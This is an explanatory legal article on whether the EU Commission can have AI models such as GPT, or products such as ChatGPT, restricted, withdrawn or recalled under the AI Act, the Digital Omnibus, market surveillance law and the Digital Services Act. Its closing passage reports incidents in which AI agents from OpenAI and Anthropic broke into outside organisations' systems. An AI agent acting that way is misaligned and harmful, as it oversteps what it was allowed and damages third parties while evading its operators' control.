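# Can the EU order AI models like ChatGPT off the market?

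## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024 and applied in stages. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. General-purpose models, such as the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. One of the new powers concerns whether a model may stay on the EU market, and much of the press coverage highlighted it.

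Two days before the date, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), reported that Brussels could fine firms that break the Act "or cut off their access to the EU market". The Next Web ran the headline *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In China, 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, wrote that the EU could even require providers to take models off the market. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, backed the claim when a journalist asked him about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, answering that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), reported the remark as something new from Brussels. In Austria, Heute's *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten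 Strafen* (2026) warned of bans. A hurried reader could easily conclude from these headlines that the EU can switch off ChatGPT, though none of them uses those words.

The claim has a legal basis. The Commission may formally request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. It now also supervises ChatGPT as a product. But OpenAI would have to carry out the removal, because EU officials can't shut ChatGPT off themselves. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported in late August that the EU had not yet pursued any company for misconduct.

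The Commission and lawyers tend to describe this power more carefully than headlines do. The Commission's FAQ, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, lists "requesting a provider" to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and presents talks with the company as the preferred first step. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, also uses "request", and only "in serious cases". Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reserves removal for "the most extreme case" but writes that the EU can "require" it. Whether such a request amounts to an order is a legal question that the choice of verb does not settle.

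### The model and the product

Lawmakers at first planned to regulate only AI applications, and added the underlying models after ChatGPT's public launch in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The Act therefore has one set of rules for AI systems and another, in Chapter V, for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU amended both sets through the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text.

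Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. The article does not define "AI model" on its own, but it defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping, until the company places them on the market.

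ChatGPT illustrates the difference between a model and a system. A GPT model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that a computer uses to turn a prompt into a reply. ChatGPT is the product people log in to, which combines a GPT model with a website and app, accounts, saved conversations, search and other tools. The Act calls this kind of product a general-purpose AI system. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models.

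OpenAI is the provider of both, since a provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, which use them to build their own products. OpenAI could therefore withdraw a model or ChatGPT without withdrawing the other. Withdrawing one GPT model from the EU would affect every product there that runs on it, but ChatGPT could switch to a different model. OpenAI could also withdraw ChatGPT and keep selling other companies access to the model.

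### Which models carry the heavier duties

Within general-purpose models, the Act has a category for those "with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its possible effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also place a model in it by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

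Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. A machine performing a billion billion of these every second would need about 116 days to reach that total. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The leading GPT models very likely fall within the class of models with systemic risk.

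What the provider owes depends on the class. Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. Providers must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its testing, ready for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

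Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks, including cyberattacks, incidents with nuclear material or with chemical and biological agents, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and loss of human control over AI.

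Neither article requires the Commission's approval before a model launches, so the Act does not set up a licensing system for models. However, a company outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market, unless the model is open-source and does not present systemic risk. The Commission can therefore deal with a company like OpenAI through a representative in the EU.

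### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

These words come from the law on physical goods, where a regulator may want a faulty toaster removed from shops and perhaps returned by people who bought it. Article 3 applies them to AI only in part.

| Term | Meaning in Article 3 | What it would involve for a model on its provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Making available | Supplying a system or general-purpose model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Letting customers in the EU use the model, through an app or a programming interface |
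| Restriction | No definition | Offering the model to fewer customers, or with fewer functions |
| Withdrawal | Any measure aiming to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available | Ending the offer of the model in the EU |
| Recall | Any measure aiming at the return, taking out of service or disabling of an AI system already made available to deployers | Cutting off customers in the EU who already use the model |

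The Act's definition of making available covers both AI systems and general-purpose models, but its definitions of withdrawal and recall cover only AI systems. Article 93, the source of the Commission's power, nevertheless lets it request that providers "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act doesn't define withdrawal or recall for models, and the Omnibus did not add definitions. The most likely explanation is that lawmakers built the vocabulary around applications before they added models.

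The lack of definitions of "withdrawal" and "recall" for models is more likely to cause trouble over scope than to undermine the power as a whole. Article 3 does not say whether a company that recalls a model must also ensure that every other firm disables the products built on it. A provider's lawyers could argue that a company cannot fairly be fined for failing to do something the law never defines. That argument looks weak against the power as a whole, because Article 93 names the model expressly and the two definitions still make sense if "system" is replaced with "model". Withdrawal would then apply to future supply, and recall to what customers already have.

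Read literally, the definition of recall does not cover private users' access. It refers to systems made available to "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system other than in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe at home is not a deployer. In practice, a withdrawal should cover private users, because it would end the supply.

Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a model that people use over the internet. The model runs on the provider's servers, so once those servers stop answering requests from the EU, new and existing customers all lose access. A provider could choose to separate the two measures, for instance by closing the model to new customers while honouring existing contracts. The measures differ more when users have downloaded the model, because the provider cannot disable the copies on their computers.

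All of these terms concern supply to the EU market. OpenAI could comply with even a full recall by refusing requests from the EU, and could keep serving the rest of the world from the same machines. "Switch off" is therefore a poor description of a recall, though users in the EU would lose access either way.

### Who supervises what

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Article 88 gives it exclusive powers over Chapter V and has it entrust the work to its AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission, and under Article 3 every reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission. A national authority worried about a model can ask the Commission to use its powers but cannot use them itself.

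National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems. Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale and has powers from EU product-safety law. These powers are more direct than the one in Article 93. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can prohibit the system on its national market. It is unclear how ready the authorities are. They also serve as national contact points, and according to Marcelin, the Commission's list of those had entries for only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

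ChatGPT is an exception to national supervision. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has supervised most AI systems built on their provider's own model. It also supervises systems that belong to the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported that on 31 August 2026 ChatGPT joined the list of services subject to that law's stricter rules. The AI Office can therefore use one set of powers to deal with OpenAI about the GPT model and another to deal with it about ChatGPT.

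Anyone who tells a friend that the EU can pull ChatGPT is running several propositions together, and they do not stand or fall as one:

1. The EU may demand that a provider remove a general-purpose model from its market. This depends on the wording of Article 93 and on the steps that must come before such a demand.
2. The provider must obey. Here the question is what "request" means in law, and what a refusal would cost.
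3. The EU's powers reach ChatGPT itself and not only the model inside it. That depends on the rules for AI systems, and on what the AI Office may do under them.
4. The EU has actually made a company remove a model or product in this way. No reading of the Act can establish that, only the record of enforcement since 2 August 2026.

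## What the Commission can demand of a model's provider

Article 93(1)(c) gives the Commission the power to have a model withdrawn, while points (a) and (b) cover milder measures. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request any of the three "where necessary and appropriate".

Under point (a), the Commission may request that a provider take appropriate measures to meet its duties under Article 53, such as keeping technical documentation, or under Article 54, on representatives in the EU. Point (a) does not cover Article 55, so if a provider skipped the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires, the Commission could fine it but could not use point (a) to request the tests.

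Under point (b), the Commission may request measures to mitigate risk, such as stronger safeguards against using the model for cyberattacks. It must first have evaluated the model under Article 92, and the evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission needs evidence for this concern, but it doesn't have to prove the risk, or show that the model has already caused harm or that the provider has broken a rule.

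Point (c), on restriction, withdrawal and recall, has no such threshold. It does not mention an evaluation, a breach or a systemic risk.

### A wide and a narrow reading

On a wide reading, lawmakers left the conditions out of point (c) on purpose. They attached one to point (b) and could have done the same here. They could also have limited point (c) to the most capable models, as they did in paragraph 3 of the same article, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Instead, point (c) refers simply to "the model". On this reading, the Commission could request the withdrawal of any general-purpose model whenever this was necessary and appropriate, even if the provider had complied with every rule.

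The narrow reading relies on *Recital 164*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. There, lawmakers wrote that "compliance with the obligations should be enforceable" through requests, including requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On this view, a withdrawal is a way to make a provider meet its obligations, so the Commission would need to find a breach, or at least identify a systemic risk, before requesting one. The argument's weakness is that a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot add a condition the article lacks.

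The principle of proportionality limits the power more reliably. EU institutions must choose measures that suit their aim and go no further than necessary, and the opening words of Article 93 repeat that test. If a small company had failed to publish the summary of its training content, a request under point (a) could solve the problem, so a request to withdraw the model would almost certainly fail in court. The Commission would have a much better case if the company had ignored requests under point (a) for a year, or if its model gave usable help with biological weapons and no safeguard worked.

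The wide reading is therefore probably right about which models the power covers, and the narrow one is close to right about when the Commission could use it. They differ most over a dangerous model whose provider has broken no rule. An older model could be in this position, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. No court has yet decided between the two readings.

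### The steps before a request

Under *Recital 162*, the AI Office can open a case based on its own monitoring or at a national authority's request, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. The scientific panel can also send the Office an alert if a simple majority of its members agrees. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

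The usual path from there has several steps, but few of them are compulsory.

| Step | What happens | Must it come before a request to withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | The AI Office and the provider talk informally | No |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission asks for documents or other information, sets a deadline and warns of fines | No |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, or experts acting for the Commission, examine the model | No, though it must come before a request for mitigation measures |
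| Structured dialogue (Article 93(2)) | The AI Office discusses possible measures with the provider | No |
| Binding commitments (Article 93(3)) | The provider of a model with systemic risk offers mitigation measures, and the Commission may make them binding | No |
| Hearing (Article 94) | The provider has at least 10 working days to respond | Yes, unless the matter is too urgent |

The AI Office has held compliance dialogues since 2025, and the European Commission expects to continue or intensify them. The Act has no separate article on these dialogues. Under Article 91, the Commission can also request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may choose to hold a structured dialogue before the Commission makes the request.

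Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, either to assess compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks if the model is in the most capable class. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission may then request access to the model, including its source code.

Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which was adopted on 20 July 2026 and sets out the Commission's procedures, that access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that when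 the Commission published a draft in March, a Dutch business association, AI & Partners, objected that companies could not contest the terms of access before complying.

Before the Commission makes any request, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make these commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its promise.

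The Act would therefore let the Commission request a model's withdrawal immediately after an alarming report, provided it heard the company first. But the Commission would then have to explain to a court why milder steps would not have worked.

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, including the right to a hearing. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, notify the company without delay and explain how to challenge it. It can act without a prior hearing only in urgent cases, for reasons such as health or safety, and must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

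A company can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission act, and can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. Starting a case does not suspend the act, so a provider that wanted to keep its model on the market in the meantime would have to ask the court for a suspension. The courts review only acts with binding legal effects, so a provider can challenge a Commission request there only if it has such effects.

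### Whether a request binds

A provider's lawyers could argue from the wording of Article 93 that a request under it is not binding. Articles 91 and 92 also provide for requests, but they add that the provider "shall" supply the information or access. Article 93 has no equivalent sentence, and it uses the words "by decision" only for commitments. In the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, lawmakers gave the AI Office an express power to "order" measures concerning AI systems, but they left the word "request" in Article 93.

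The penalty for refusing is a stronger argument on the other side. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". By contrast, when the AI Office investigates an AI system, the Omnibus lets it send a "simple request" for information, but it must tell the company that it has no obligation to answer. The company risks a fine only if it answers falsely.

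Two further points support the view that a request is binding. artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that Article 93 does not expressly require providers to comply, but links compliance to their general duty under Article 53(3) to cooperate with the Commission. And in its procedural regulation, the Commission says it requests access to a model by "decision", the usual form of a binding act in EU law. It has not described requests under Article 93 this way, but the example shows that a request can be a binding decision.

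A request for withdrawal is therefore best understood as a legal obligation that the provider can challenge in court, and "order" fairly describes its effect on the provider.

### What a refusal could cost

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for providers with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so one with a turnover of EUR 20 billion risks a fine of up to EUR 600 million. The limit for smaller providers is EUR 15 million, which is more than 3% of their turnover. It amounts to 15% for a company with a turnover of EUR 100 million.

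These are maximums. When setting the actual amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the amount proportionate, and take into account any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice.

The same maximum applies to all four grounds for a fine in Article 101: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing a requested measure, and denying access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum for the information and access violations, 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures probably come from Article 99(5), which covers false or incomplete information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

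A fine would also take time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can also ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, which court proceedings can extend. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

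Under the Act, model providers do not face a daily penalty that grows until they comply. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when explaining how to set the amount, and the procedural regulation includes such payments in its time limits, but neither text empowers the Commission to impose them. The mentions look like leftovers from other EU laws that grant this power. The Omnibus created daily penalties for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, but not for models.

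These articles also do not give the Commission any technical means of shutting a model down. Evaluators may get access "to inspect and modify the system state" while they interact with a model, but only for the evaluation. If a provider paid its fine and kept the model on sale, the Commission's main option would be to open another case and impose another fine. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider twice for the same continuing refusal.

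### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to "order interim measures" by decision before it opens proceedings for a fine. These can include preventing a general-purpose model from being made available on the market. The Commission must show urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

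This part looks like the strongest support for the claim that the EU can order a model off the market, but it also has the weakest legal basis, because the Commission wrote it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act, while the Commission adopted the regulation as an implementing act. An implementing act fills in the details of a parent law but cannot create important new powers.

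The AI Act authorised the Commission to write rules on two subjects. Article 92(6) covers the arrangements and conditions for evaluations, including the choice of experts. Article 101(6) covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions interim measures or Article 93. Article 5(3) is also hard to justify under Article 101(6), because it applies before any such proceedings open. The regulation's preamble gives reasons for its rules on evaluations, hearings, access to the file and time limits, but none for interim measures.

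In early commentary, PPC Land pointed out that the draft would let the Commission pull a model before any formal finding, and the law firm CMS mentioned the power in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Neither asked where the power came from. The objection therefore rests on a reading of the texts, and no court has tested it.

The Commission's best answer would be *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), an order of the Court of Justice in a competition case. Camera Care, a Belfast company that sold and repaired photographic equipment, complained that the camera maker Hasselblad had cut off its supplies. It asked the Commission to make Hasselblad resume deliveries during the investigation. The Commission replied that it had no legal basis to do this. The competition regulation of the time empowered it to require companies, by decision,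 to end an infringement, but did not mention interim measures.

The Court held that this power included the power to take interim measures, because a company's conduct during an investigation could otherwise make the final decision "ineffectual or even illusory". It allowed such measures only in urgent cases, to prevent serious and irreparable damage or a situation that is intolerable for the public interest. They must be temporary and go no further than the situation requires. The companies keep their procedural rights, and anyone harmed can go to court.

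The same reasoning could apply to AI models. If a company released the weights of a dangerous model for download, withdrawing the model several months later would achieve little, because copies would already be on other people's computers. On this argument, the power to stop a release in time is already implicit in the AI Act, and Article 5(3) only makes it explicit.

But the parallel is incomplete, because the interim power in *Camera Care* grew out of an express power to take binding decisions. The Court contrasted those decisions with the "recommendations" that the Commission could send to persuade a company before resorting to legal enforcement. A request under Article 93 falls between the two. It resembles a decision because refusal can lead to a fine, but lawmakers avoided calling it a decision or an order. If a request is binding, as the penalty suggests, the Commission's argument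 becomes much stronger. Even then, a court might ask why lawmakers left an interim power out of the AI Act when they had expressly included one in Article 70 of the Digital Services Act.

An interim order would also be hard to enforce. Article 101 allows fines for breaking the AI Act itself and for refusing a measure requested under Article 93, but it does not list disobeying an order under the implementing regulation. The Commission could still fine the underlying infringement if it could prove it, but a fine for ignoring the order would need a broad reading of the Act.

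Experience from competition law suggests such orders would be rare. *Unlocking the Power of the European Commission to Order Interim Measures*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, describes the equivalent power there as "long-forgotten", with few decisions and a handful of court rulings.

The Commission may be able to act fast without Article 5(3). It could send an urgent request for withdrawal under Article 93(1)(c), hear the provider afterwards, and rely on the fine that Article 101 expressly sets for refusing. A provider would find this harder to challenge because Parliament and the Council clearly granted the power.

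## ChatGPT as a product: who could have it withdrawn

Authorities could also have ChatGPT withdrawn from the EU market without acting against the GPT model inside it. Article 74 of the AI Act applies the market surveillance law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), to AI systems, so authorities can deal with a chatbot much as they deal with an unsafe toy or phone charger.

### How a system comes off the market

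Articles 79 to 83 set out the procedure. It normally begins when a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Under Article 79, the authority must check whether the system complies with the Act before it can require a correction, withdrawal or recall. The company has the same right to a hearing as the provider of a model.

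If the company misses the deadline and the authority imposes a national measure, the authority must notify the Commission and the other member states, which can object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries' authorities must restrict the system too, so a ban that starts in one country can spread across the EU. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the country and the company, then decides whether the measure is justified. Every member state must follow a decision to uphold the measure, and if the Commission rejects it, the country that imposed it must lift it.

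| Step | Usual time limit | Time limit if the system breaks a ban in Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | 15 working days at most | 15 working days at most |
| Other authorities or the Commission object | 3 months from the notification | 30 days from the notification |
| The Commission decides on a contested measure | 6 months from the notification | 60 days from the notification |

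The remaining articles mainly concern high-risk systems, such as those used to select staff or as safety components in machines. Article 80 lets an authority intervene when a provider has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal failures, such as missing technical documentation.

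### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Before July 2026, Article 75 let the AI Office supervise a system whose provider had also developed its model, but did not exclude national authorities. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made the Office's role exclusive. It also extended that role to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group, and to systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

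National authorities keep authority over some systems that companies build on their own models. These are systems related to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. The exceptions also cover, within limits, systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. As worded, none of these exceptions applies to very large platforms and search engines.

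ChatGPT falls under the AI Office for two reasons. OpenAI makes both the product and the model, and in August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

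The designation may not cover everything ChatGPT does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many conversations never involve a web search, and they regard the status of the chat function as unsettled. This makes little difference under the AI Act, because the AI Office would supervise ChatGPT even without the designation.

A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the AI Act can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office must say within four months whether it will act. Members of the public can also complain. Before the Office bans or withdraws a system from a country's market, it must notify that country's authority but does not need its consent.

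### What the AI Office can order

The Omnibus gave the AI Office the powers of a national market surveillance authority. Under Article 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020, these include requiring a company to stop offering a product, to withdraw or recall it immediately, or to make it unusable. If the company fails to act, the Office can itself prohibit the product or order its withdrawal or recall.

The Office can also formally decide that a company has broken the Act. Under Article 75c, it "shall, where relevant, order" the company to take the measures needed to comply. Before deciding, the Office must send its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. The company can offer commitments, which the Office may make binding instead of adopting such a decision. Because the Office can issue orders for AI systems, there is no need to argue over whether a "request" is binding,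 a question that does arise for models under Article 93.

The Omnibus contains no express power to take interim measures against AI systems. The provisional measures in Article 79 differ from interim measures because an authority takes them after it has found a breach and the company has failed to correct it.

In an urgent case, the AI Office would probably rely on Article 16(3). Recital 33 of the Omnibus supports this because it names Article 16(3) as a power the Office may use, although it also bars the Office from using a general power to get round the limits on a more specific one. OpenAI could reply that Article 16 requires a finding of danger or non-compliance first, and that the Office must send preliminary findings before it establishes a breach. Neither argument is clearly right. If the problem lay in ChatGPT's search function and also broke the Digital Services Act, the Commission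 could use that Act's express interim power.

Refusing an order would be expensive. A large company usually faces the same maximum fine as a model provider, but breaching the bans in Article 5 raises the maximum to 7% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 35 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. That would be about EUR 2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of EUR 20 billion.

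The Office does not have to wait for further legislation to use its powers. The Commission "may" adopt detailed rules on companies' access to the case file, but the Omnibus does not make the powers depend on them. An implementing act is still due to specify the details of the limitation periods, but Article 75c already sets the basic period at five years.

### What ChatGPT could be withdrawn for today

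A withdrawal under Article 79 requires a breach of the Act, which currently imposes few duties for general chatbots. The rules for high-risk systems would have added many more, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned, among other things, systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as a person's age, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that pushed vulnerable users towards self-harm might fall under this ban, although the authority would have to show more than that the chatbot gave a bad answer.

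Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. OpenAI would probably not be in breach if one user found an obscure way round ChatGPT's filters, but its defence would be much weaker if the method became widely known and still worked months later.

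Under the transparency duties in Article 50, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. An authority could require OpenAI to add missing marks, but it would struggle to justify withdrawing ChatGPT for this reason unless OpenAI persistently refused to add them.

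This leaves a gap if a chatbot is dangerous but breaks none of these rules, for example because it gives poor medical advice. Article 82 would not apply, since it covers only high-risk systems. An authority might use Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020, which also covers products that follow the rules but are liable to compromise users' health or safety. However, that regulation does not apply where more specific EU rules have the same objective, and OpenAI could argue that Article 82 is such a rule.

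The AI Office would face a further difficulty, because Article 75 tasks it with enforcing obligations under the AI Act, and none would have been breached. So for now, the EU's power over ChatGPT as a product is stronger than its power over the model, but the grounds for using it are narrower, since Article 93, which covers the model, does not expressly require a breach.

### Three products and their supervisors

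Under the AI Act, only the AI Office could order OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. If it did, other companies' products built on the same GPT model would continue to work. National authorities would still supervise businesses that use ChatGPT, and could act against a company that used it to make intimate images of someone without consent, for instance. Other authorities can also act against ChatGPT under other laws, as Italy's data protection authority did under privacy rules in 2023.

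A start-up that builds its own chatbot on a GPT model would normally answer to a national authority. Suppose a Portuguese company sells a companion chatbot that manipulates lonely users into harmful decisions. The Portuguese authority could require the company to withdraw the chatbot and, if it refused, ban the product in Portugal. If neither the Commission nor another national authority objected within 30 days, the other EU countries would have to ban it too. ChatGPT and all other products built on the same model would stay available.

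If the GPT model itself caused the problem, the Portuguese authority would have to ask the Commission to act. The AI Office would take over supervision of the chatbot if OpenAI bought the start-up or a very large online platform built the chatbot into its service.

The national financial supervisor would oversee a bank's credit-scoring tool, even if the bank had trained its own general-purpose model, because of the exception for financial institutions. Scoring people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, but the supervisor cannot enforce the high-risk requirements until December 2027. Even then, a tool already in use would be exempt unless the bank significantly changed its design.

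Once the rules applied to the tool, the supervisor could have it withdrawn. The bank would need another way to assess loan applications, but other products built on the same model would be unaffected. If the supervisor needed information about the model to finish its investigation, it could ask the AI Office, which would have to supply the relevant information within 30 days.

### Blocking access

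All these orders depend on the company's cooperation. If it refused and accepted the fines, the closest option to switching ChatGPT off would be an order to block access to it, which other companies can carry out. EU law provides for such blocking in two places, both with strict conditions.

Under Article 14(4)(k) of Regulation 2019/1020, an authority may use this power only if no other effective means can eliminate a serious risk, meaning one that requires rapid intervention. It must first require the removal of content that refers to the product from a website or app, or the display of a clear warning. If this order is ignored, the authority can require providers of online services to restrict access to the website or app. Those providers could include app stores and probably internet access providers.

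The AI Office has this power over ChatGPT because the Omnibus gave it every power in Article 14(4). Lawmakers seem to have had online shops in mind, where removing a listing stops the sale of a dangerous product. The rule fits ChatGPT awkwardly because people use the product through the website itself. An order would also have to be proportionate and respect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Blocking a service with so many lawful uses would be hard to justify unless the danger was grave and OpenAI had refused every narrower remedy.

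The other route, under the European Union's Digital Services Act, goes through a national court. The Commission must have exhausted its own powers under that law, and the infringement must persist and cause serious harm that no other EU or national power can prevent. The Commission must give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment before it asks the regulator in the provider's country to act. Hajdari reports that for ChatGPT this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

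The Irish regulator would first require OpenAI's management to adopt a plan to end the infringement. It could ask a court to restrict access temporarily only if that failed and the infringement involved a criminal offence that threatens people's lives or safety. The court would have to restrict the service concerned rather than the whole website or app, unless this was technically impossible.

A restriction lasts four weeks, and the court can allow the regulator to extend it. According to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, an online copy of the rules, the regulator can do so only if the provider still hasn't ended the infringement and the restriction doesn't unduly limit access to lawful information. The regulator has to consider how many people are affected and whether they have adequate alternatives. OpenAI could point to its 159 million search users, and the regulator could respond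 that those users have other search engines and chatbots.

This route is unlikely to matter soon. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* reports that OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the designation's additional duties. The Commission would then have to find a breach of those duties and try its other powers, including fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, before it could ask the Irish regulator to seek a block.

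## What has been done since August 2026, and what a withdrawal would reach

By 6 December 2026, four months after its powers over general-purpose models began, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond asking companies questions. No request under Article 93, interim measure or fine had been reported, though a case against a small provider could have gone unnoticed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was assessing the replies.

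### From talks to formal questions

In the months before the EU's enforcement powers began, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. On 31 July Commission officials said that both companies had briefed them before the incidents became public. The officials left open whether to "follow up more formally", Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Members of the European Parliament were less well informed. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained about the OpenAI case: "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

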